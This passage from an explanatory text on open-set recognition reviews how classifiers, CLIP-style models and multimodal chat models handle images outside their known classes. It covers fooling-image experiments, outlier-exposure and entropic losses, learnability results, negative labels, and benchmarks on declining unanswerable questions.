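A training set can include examples of unknown images, or outliers. The obvious way to use them is to add one more class, "none of these", with its own logit. In the earlier softmax example, the striped image had a school bus logit of 12 and a confidence of 99.27%. If training gives the new class a logit of 14 for that image, the confidence for "school bus" drops to 11.9% and "none of these" gets 88.0%. It is harder to get a high logit for "none of these" on unknown images that were not in the training set.

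### Fooling images as an extra class

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images to fool a trained network, added them to the training set as a new class, and trained another network on the enlarged set. They then repeated the search on the new network to see whether they could still find images that fooled it.

With handwritten digits, the researchers began with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and added 1,000 in each later round. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports 15 networks, the original and one from each of 14 rounds of retraining. The table shows some of them.

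| Network | Fooling images in training | Error on real digits | Median confidence in new fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 0.87% | 97.42% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.83% | 72.52% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 0.98% | 76.13% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 1.01% | 99.96% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 0.95% | 99.15% |

The fourth and seventh networks were somewhat harder to fool, but the improvement didn't last. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, and the median confidence in new ones was still 99.15%.

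The networks had learned the old fooling images almost perfectly. The fifteenth network misclassified 0.79% of its 12,300 validation images, or about 97. Based on its error rate on the 10,000 real digits in that set, about 95 of these errors were on digits, so it got only about two of the 2,300 held-out fooling images wrong. The search still found new fooling images.

Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. The group added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as a normal class has, and trained an AlexNet from scratch, which took about ten days. The median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the fooling class was not made larger than the others.

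Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from MNIST digits. This seems plausible because a handwritten digit is a few simple strokes on a plain background. They also tested the new AlexNet on 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from PicBreeder. It put 45 in the fooling class, although it had never trained on CPPN pictures of that kind. The network had apparently learned what CPPN images look like in general.

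This explains the success but also limits it, because the second search used CPPNs again and so produced only more images in the style the network had learned to reject. The group did not report a search with static or gradient ascent against the retrained network. The network might also still label a photograph of yellow-and-black cloth a school bus, since it doesn't look like a CPPN drawing. The group ran only one round on ImageNet, whereas the digit networks regained their high confidence in fooling images after two temporary drops.

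### Retraining only the last layer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 12,000 fooling images for each network, 10,000 of them for training. They retrained only the final layer of each pretrained network. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on ordinary photographs had returned to its earlier level. The table gives the median confidence that each search reached before and after retraining.

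| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 90.8% → 84.0% | 51.6% → 60.1% | 79.5% → 75.4% |
| Direct, longer | 99.9% → 99.7% | 79.5% → 2.6% | 99.5% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF (scattered dots) | 96.9% → 97.2% | 98.0% → 99.7% | 99.6% → 99.99% |

Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 with pixel-encoded images. Even there, the search succeeded for 35.4% of the classes, down from 96.4%, and the mean confidence was 16.1%, well above the median. The before and after figures in the SPOOF row are not directly comparable, because the search got three times as many queries after retraining. Gupta and colleagues report that retraining delayed this search but did not stop it.

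They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but this experiment can't establish that. Only the last layer was retrained, so every image keeps the feature values $v$ it had before. If a fooling image and a photograph of a bus have the same $v$, they get the same logits whatever the last layer's weights are, so retraining that layer cannot separate them.

Even when the features differ, a single linear output for "none of these" may not be enough. Each logit is a linear function of $v$, so a class that has the highest logit at two points also has the highest logit everywhere on the line between them. Suppose one feature measures banding, and buses score about 65, plain walls 10 and dense stripes 90. A last layer that outputs "none of these" at both 10 and 90 must also output it at 65, so it would reject the buses. Real networks have many more features, which makes separation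 easier, but the same restriction applies. Training the earlier layers could move the walls and the stripes to the same side of the buses.

The AlexNet results suggest that it matters whether the whole network or only the last layer is trained. Both groups used about the same number of CPPN images as an extra class. Training the whole network reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, while training only the last layer reduced it from 90.8% to 84.0%. The training lengths and software also differed, which may explain part of the gap. Running the 2025 searches on fully retrained versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 would be a better test.

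### Training for equal probabilities

An extra class requires the features of all unknown images to lie in one region, as Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, point out. Their entropic open-set loss keeps only the $K$ known classes and trains the network to give them equal probabilities whenever the image is an outlier:

$$J(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\ -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k & \text{if } x \text{ is an outlier} \end{cases}$$

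The first line is the usual training loss. The second, the outlier loss, is lowest when every $p_k$ equals $1/K$. Suppose a classifier gives striped cloth probabilities of 0.95 for school bus, 0.01 for taxi and 0.04 for bee. With natural logarithms, the outlier loss is 2.63, compared with a minimum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities.

In the earlier formula for weight changes, the target $y_k$ becomes $1/K$ for every class when the image is an outlier:

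$$\Delta w_k = \eta\left(\tfrac{1}{K} - p_k\right)v$$

The bracket is −0.62 for school bus, +0.32 for taxi and +0.29 for bee. Training therefore lowers the school bus logit and raises the other two until all three are equal. An ordinary confidence threshold can then reject the image.

Dhamija and colleagues compared this loss with plain softmax and with adding an extra class. They set each threshold so that the system accepted 1% of the unknown test images, then measured the share of known images that it accepted and labelled correctly. They trained one network on digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, and a second on CIFAR-10, with half of the class groups in CIFAR-100 as outliers.

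| Known classes | Unknown test images | Plain softmax | Extra class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% |
| Digits | NotMNIST characters | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% |

The entropic loss did very well with the digit network. On the harder CIFAR-10 task, it barely beat the extra-class method when the unknown images came from the rest of CIFAR-100. When they were house numbers, it did worse than plain softmax, which had trained on no outliers. Training a network to be uncertain about one set of outliers can evidently make it worse at rejecting another.

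The loss also shortened the feature vectors. In the digit experiment, their average length fell from 32.3 to 1.5 for unknown images and from 94.9 to 50.1 for digits. If the last layer has no offsets $b_k$, a feature vector of zero makes all logits zero and all probabilities equal, so shortening the vectors is an easy way to reduce the outlier loss. A second loss from the same group, Objectosphere, penalises any feature length above zero for outliers and any length below a set minimum for known images. When the confidence is multiplied by the feature length, the figures in the last two rows of the table rise to 43.3% and 54.5%.

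### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used the same outlier term for image classifiers but drew their outliers from much larger and more varied collections. Their training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

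Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the images named beside it, and $\lambda$ controls how much the outliers count. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images. They usually started from a trained classifier and adjusted all its layers for a few more rounds. For the CIFAR networks, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For larger photographs, they used the full ImageNet database without the 1,000 competition classes.

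With the confidence score, the average AUROC over eight kinds of unknown image rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 66.5% to 90.6% for Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The results varied widely between kinds of unknown image. Tiny ImageNet in the table is a set of low-resolution images from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Known classes | Unknown images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
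|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 73.8% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | Textures | 66.6% | 91.4% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Textures | 70.4% | 98.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 33.7% | 76.5% |

The large gains on textures are encouraging for cases like the striped cloth. Gains were much smaller when the new classes resembled the known ones. AUROC rose by only 0.3 points when CIFAR-100 was known and CIFAR-10 unknown, and by 1.6 points on new kinds of scene. Static also remained a problem for the Tiny ImageNet classifier, which had originally given it higher confidence than real photographs in about two thirds of pairs.

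The method reduced accuracy only slightly. For one CIFAR-10 network, the error rate on known classes rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. When the network trained with outliers from the start, the error rate fell to 4.26%, and it also rejected unknown images better.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding a reject class. Training on outliers improved it, but it still did worse than a classifier trained to give outliers equal probabilities across the known classes. This result and those from Dhamija's group suggest that equal probabilities are usually the better target, with house numbers as an exception. Neither group evolved new fooling images against its retrained networks.

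### Choosing the outliers

The choice of outliers can matter as much as the loss. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unknown images. Outliers from a generative network helped slightly, raising AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6% in one comparison. Further training on real pictures from the web raised it to 97.2%.

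Variety among the outliers helped more than quantity. The group trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of detection performance. The area was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely changed it. Using only 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as using far more.

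Training outliers that resemble the known classes can be more useful than outliers that look very different. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with letters as outliers also rejected CIFAR photographs, but one trained with CIFAR photographs did not reject letters. Colour photographs differ from digits in so many ways that the network can reject them without learning much about the shapes of digits.

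But training on similar outliers isn't enough either. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the hardest outliers for their network, it got better at detecting the most difficult unknown images and slightly worse at detecting noise. A sensible collection for the bus classifier would therefore include tractors and vans as well as fabrics and static, but it would still leave out most of what a camera might capture.

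### Why a sample cannot stand for everything else

If a network rejects all of 3,000 outliers that were drawn at random from one source and not used in training, one can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.1% of images from that source. This figure doesn't apply to other sources, such as a search for fooling images, whose results also change whenever the network does. The fifteenth digit network could therefore reject nearly all the old fooling images and still accept new ones.

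Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the limits of learning to reject images of which training contains no examples. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, a learning algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled images $S$ from the known classes. At test time it faces a mixture $D$ of known and unknown images. Let $R_D(h)$ be the average error of classifier $h$ on that mixture. The problem is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

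$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every mixture $D$ under consideration. In words, the algorithm's error must approach that of the best available classifier as the training set grows, and one rate $\epsilon(n)$ has to hold for all the mixtures.

One of their impossibility theorems covers the case where any mixture of known and unknown images is possible, including mixtures in which the two overlap. In that case, no algorithm can meet the definition if the available classifiers differ in which images they reject.

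A small example makes the reason clear. Suppose half of all test images are known, and one in ten known images is a close-up of a bus that shows only yellow paint and black rails. The unknown images are either all tractors, or all pieces of striped cloth that look exactly like the close-ups. A classifier that handles everything else correctly still has to accept or reject the stripes, with these error rates:

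| Unknown images | Accept stripes | Reject stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Tractors | 0% | 5% |
| Striped cloth | 50% | 5% |

The best classifier accepts the stripes in the first case and rejects them in the second. But the training images are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't distinguish them, even with a million more photographs of buses. If it accepts the stripes, it may do 45 points worse than the best classifier, and if it rejects them, it may do 5 points worse.

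Fang and colleagues assume that the training data contains no outliers, so their theorem doesn't directly cover outlier exposure. The reasoning in the example still applies if the same outliers are added to the training data in both cases. Adding 10,000 photographs of foxes gives no information about whether later images will show tractors or cloth. Adding photographs of the cloth would help, but someone would have to know in advance that cloth would appear.

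Ruling out overlap doesn't make the problem learnable in general. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, it is then learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the guarantee has little practical value because the number of possible images is so large. With 256 levels for each of AlexNet's 154,587 input values, that number has about 372,000 digits.

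Requiring a single rate for all mixtures is also strict. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish this requirement from non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker standard, but it would not help in the example with the close-ups, because the error never approaches the best possible value in at least one of the two cases.

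Restricting the possible unknown images can also make the problem learnable. According to Fang and colleagues, it is learnable when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style. For a classifier of road photographs, this condition might hold if the only unknown images were television static. It would not hold if they included tractors photographed on the same roads and by the same camera as the school buses.

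## Models that accept any label

Vision-language models learn from images and text together, so a user can add almost any class by typing its name instead of collecting photographs of it. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested six such classifiers and concluded that they still face the problem of unknown classes. The user has to supply a finite list of labels, and an image may match none of them.

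### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of its own caption, relative to other captions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

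To classify an image, the user turns each label into a short text such as "a photo of a school bus". *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) gives the probability of label $k$ as

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(v,\,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the image, $t_k$ is the embedding of the text of label $k$, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature, which CLIP learns in training. This is the softmax again, with the cosines divided by $\tau$ as logits. The sum includes only the labels the user typed.

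Suppose the striped image has cosines of 0.25 with "school bus", 0.20 with "taxi" and 0.18 with "bee". At a temperature of 0.01, the logits are 25, 20 and 18, and "school bus" gets a probability of 99.2%. If the user adds the label "a striped pattern" with a cosine of 0.29, it gets 98.2% and "school bus" drops to 1.8%. Adding "a brick wall" with a cosine of 0.15 instead would change almost nothing, so an extra label helps only if someone thought of stripes beforehand.

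Random noise produces the same effect. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared a noise image with the titles of ten famous artworks. The highest cosine similarity was 0.18, with the "Mona Lisa". At a temperature of 0.01, the ten rounded cosines would give that title a probability of about 78%. The noise had a cosine of 0.28 with the caption "random noise image", so that caption would have received almost all of the probability if it had been included.

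### When the correct label is missing

Miller's group tested each classifier twice on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, first with all 1,000 labels available and then with each photograph's correct label removed. Every answer in the second test is therefore wrong, and a good rejection score should separate these answers from the correct ones in the first test.

With the full list, CLIP labelled 62.1% of the photographs correctly. When the researchers set a threshold on softmax confidence that kept 95% of these correct answers, 46.2% of all accepted answers were correct. For LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six, the figure was 58.4% when the threshold was set on the entropy, or spread, of its probabilities. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct would keep 3.4% of CLIP's correct answers and 11.1% of LanguageBind's.

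These percentages depend on the mix of images. The test has 50,000 wrong answers and, for CLIP, 31,023 correct ones, so 38% would be correct even if every answer were accepted. The share of wrong answers accepted doesn't depend on the mix. The published counts imply that, with the threshold at 95%, this share was about 69% for CLIP and 53% for LanguageBind. The test is also hard, because many of the 999 remaining labels are closely related to the missing one.

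For CLIP, the highest raw cosine was a worse rejection score than softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 72.2% against 79.7%. Vaze's group found that the maximum logit, its counterpart in ordinary classifiers, did better than confidence. CLIP's cosines seem more informative when compared with one another than on their own.

Miller and colleagues also tested seven object detectors, which find and label several objects in one photograph. Most have a built-in option for "background", but they still produced about 20 to 300 wrong labels per image when the correct labels were missing. Many of these wrong labels had low scores, but at a threshold that kept 95% of correct detections, at most 21.9% of accepted detections were correct.

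### Adding labels for everything else

One remedy is to add "negative" labels to the list and reject any image that matches one of them best. Miller's group tried random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl". The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 of them.

| Classifier | Wrong answers without the correct label | Accuracy with the full list |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50,000 → 35,092 | 62.1% → 57.3% |
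| SigLIP | 50,000 → 26,110 | 75.7% → 69.0% |
| ImageBind | 50,000 → 22,872 | 76.8% → 68.4% |
| LanguageBind | 50,000 → 21,230 | 78.5% → 69.1% |

The nonsense words caught more than half of ImageBind's wrong answers, but also about 4,200 photographs it had labelled correctly. In some classifiers, they mainly caught low-confidence answers, which a threshold would have rejected anyway. Random embeddings that correspond to no text had a more drastic effect on SigLIP. With 2,500 of them, it gave only 2,258 wrong answers, but its accuracy fell to 21.1%.

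Later methods choose real words. NegLabel, which *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* builds on, searches a large body of text for words whose embeddings are unlike those of the known labels. *TINS* (2026) picks words from WordNet by comparing them with the average image embedding of each known class. *NegAS* (2026) has a language model propose the negative labels for an object detector, then discards labels, such as "school bus" and "sofa", that are too similar to a known class.

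Discarding similar words protects the known classes, since an image from the known class "bus" might otherwise match "school bus" best and be rejected. But it also removes the names of the unknown objects that are hardest to reject. For a classifier of school buses, taxis and bees, this rule could easily keep "curtain" and drop "tractor".

A user could instead list every noun in the dictionary as a possible answer. Miller and colleagues tested a smaller version of this by adding more and more WordNet classes that were related to ImageNet's, but not too closely. As the list grew, the models became less accurate and worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, because each added label is another chance for a wrong label to score higher than the right one.

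### One image for many captions

Freiberger and colleagues searched for a single image that scores highly for many unrelated captions, which they call a CLIPMasterPrint. The search looks for the image $x$ that does best on its worst caption:

$$\max_x \; \min_k \; \cos\big(v(x),\, t_k\big)$$

At each step, the program finds the caption with the lowest cosine similarity to the image and changes the pixels to raise that similarity. The group ran this gradient search from random pixels and from an ordinary picture, whose pixel values could each change by at most 15 levels out of 255. They also ran an evolutionary search that needs only CLIP's scores, not its weights. It varies the compressed code that an image generator's decoder turns into a picture.

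For the ten artworks, the real pictures had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. The image that started from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, so it matched each title, including "Mona Lisa", better than the real artwork did. A second experiment used 25 ImageNet labels as captions. The gradient image that started from random pixels scored higher than all but one of the 1,250 validation photographs of those classes (99.92%).

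The group links this weakness to the modality gap, a separation between the regions where CLIP places images and texts. Even a photograph and its ideal caption usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Images unlike any photograph may have embeddings closer to the text region, and therefore to many captions at once.

To test this, the researchers moved the image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their centres. The table shows the share of photographs that each fooling image outscored before and after the shift.

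| Search | 25 targeted classes | Other 975 classes | Same image after the shift | New image after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from random pixels | 99.92% | 87.3% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Gradient, from a picture | 99.76% | 88.6% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Evolutionary | 97.92% | 74.0% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The collapse in the fourth column is weak evidence, because the search had tuned those images to the unshifted embeddings. The last column is a better test because it shows new searches run with the smaller gap. These did clearly worse, which supports the proposed link, but the strongest new image still outscored most photographs. The high figures for classes the search never targeted suggest that one image can match whole groups of related labels. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same general kind, were also vulnerable.

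These images are a greater danger to image search than to classification. Image search ranks many images against one caption, so a master image can come first for both "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". In classification, the captions are ranked for a single image, and the ten titles score almost equally. At a temperature of 0.01, the rounded cosines would give the leading title a probability of only about 18%, so a confidence threshold would reject the image, although a threshold on the raw cosine would accept it. Adding the caption "random noise image" would not have caught it, because the image's cosine with that caption was only 0.24.

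### Questions whose correct answer is missing

A multimodal chat model writes its answer as text, so it can reply "yellow and black stripes" even when the question offers only vehicles. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether models answer outside the given options when a multiple-choice question has no correct answer. They removed the correct option, replaced all the options with irrelevant ones, or paired the question with an unrelated image. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* describes this task as the form out-of-distribution detection is taking for such models.

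A model scored a point only if it answered the ordinary version of a question correctly and declined the unsolvable version, with the answer options in every rotated order. The researchers compared plain questions with two kinds of help: an added option such as "None of the above", and an instruction to pick that option if nothing else fits. The upper bound on a model's score is its accuracy on the ordinary questions.

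| Model | Problem | Plain question | Added option | Instruction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Correct option missing | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Correct option missing | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4V | Correct option missing | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% | 80.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unrelated image | 0.0% | 39.3% | 31.7% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | Unrelated image | 53.4% | 50.6% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
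| GPT-4V | Unrelated image | 62.4% | 61.5% | 57.9% | 75.3% |

LLaVA-1.5 could have answered "none of these" to a question that didn't list that option, but it almost never did. Adding the option helped it a great deal but hurt LLaVA-NeXT-34B, so a model that can give an answer won't necessarily tend to give it.

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 27 models, including Claude-Haiku-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which are much newer than GPT-4V. Each of the 22,831 questions has five options, the last of which is "None of the above", and that option is correct for 14.57% of the questions. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest overall accuracy, 77.26%, but chose "None of the above" for only 51.78% of the questions where that was the correct answer. Claude-Haiku-5.5 did so for 47.38% and Qwen3-VL-235B for 34.59%, although Qwen3-VL-235B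 was the most accurate model when one of the other four options was correct (82.99%).

Within the Qwen family, at least, the model that was better at recognition was only slightly better at rejection. The 235-billion-parameter model scored four points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one on answerable questions and two points higher on correct use of "None of the above". Five human annotators rejected unsupported options more reliably than any of the models, though they were no better at recognising what was in the pictures.

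Telling models to be careful mostly makes them reject more questions, both rightly and wrongly. When Tong's group told 20 open-source models to choose "None of the above" if the visual evidence was insufficient, correct uses of that answer rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but wrong uses also rose, from 5.2% to 11.2%. The models did not improve on a measure of how well they distinguished questions where that answer was right from those where it was wrong. The instruction had much the same effect as a stricter confidence threshold.

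*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies on LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model. Without any of them, the model detected 78.1% of unrelated images but only 32.3% of cases where the correct option was missing. Ordinary classifiers similarly reject textures more easily than look-alike classes. The table shows the results for missing options.

| Remedy | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Missing options detected |
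|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to abstain | 75.7% | 56.1% |
| Threshold on softmax probability | 61.6% | 78.7% |
| Changing internal features | 80.4% | 40.9% |

The last row is the group's own method, which strengthens features associated with declining and weakens features associated with answering. It barely reduces accuracy, but the model still answers most of the unsolvable questions. On another benchmark, the instruction to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 33.2% to 93.8%, but reduced its correct answers to the answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%.

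### Noise, blank images and no image at all

Tong and colleagues also replaced every photograph with random noise, so that "None of the above" was the only correct answer. The open-source models still chose another option for nearly half of the questions. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to the 2014 experiment with static, except that here the models had a correct option available. The group did not run it on the large proprietary models.

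Some models describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about an image without including it. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions common in benchmarks, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so the wording of the request changes how the model responds.

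*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gives an example in which models received no image but were asked which of four things was visible: a purple and white striped wall, a person's arm, a purple triangle or a building. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the striped wall and GPT-5 chose the arm. A Qwen model answered "Red and white striped wall", which was not among the options. The question asked for a single phrase and offered no "none of these" option, but the models could still have replied that they had received no image.

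When the image is missing, the model has no visual input that could contradict the question, and the question implies that a picture exists. These results show how strongly the wording can determine an answer, but they don't measure how a model would respond to a meaningless image, such as a striped pattern.

Training can reduce the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) pairs each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trains the model to decline the last three. After training, the model no longer answered when the image was blank. The remaining wrong answers involved wrong images of the same kind, such as a different medical scan. The model also declined some valid images. Outlier exposure also helped least with similar images.

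### Describing an image without a list

Most of the tests above offer a list of answers, as the experiments with people did. A model that describes an image freely isn't under pressure to pick one. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared descriptions of photographs and found that multimodal chat models very rarely mentioned objects that weren't there. Older captioning systems made this mistake more often, and one added a frisbee to a scene without one.

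Those photographs showed ordinary scenes, where a familiar guess is usually right. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used pictures of objects without an essential part and found that models often reported the missing part as visible. For example, a model can report engines on an aeroplane that has none, because aeroplanes normally have them. Striped patterns pose a related problem. If a model first classifies one as a bus, what it has learned about buses then supports the wrong description.

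Open-ended questions also make it harder to tell why a model refused to answer. *MMOOC* (2026) reports relatively strong results for o1 and the Gemma-4 models but calls reliable refusal in open-ended answers "far from solved". Several models refused correctly even when given the question without the image. They may have responded to the wording or had a general tendency to refuse, so a correct refusal doesn't prove that a model used the image.

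None of these studies showed a model the yellow and black bars. A direct test would make three requests about that image: describe it, choose between "school bus", "taxi" and "bee", and choose from the same list with "none of these" added. A model that answers "stripes" to the first request and "school bus" to the second has recognised the pattern and followed the instructions. If it also answers "school bus" to the third, it has made the open-set error.

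The original picture would be a poor test because articles about it are online, and a model may have learned the story along with the image. Newly drawn bars would avoid that problem, but they would not show how a model responds to images made to fool it. Borji gave CLIP the altered photographs that one network still labelled correctly with near-total confidence. At the largest changes, CLIP chose the correct label for only 24% of the CIFAR-10 images and 33% of the ImageNet images, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. A chat model could likewise describe the 2014 bars perfectly and still be fooled by other images, which someone would have to find by running the search against that model.
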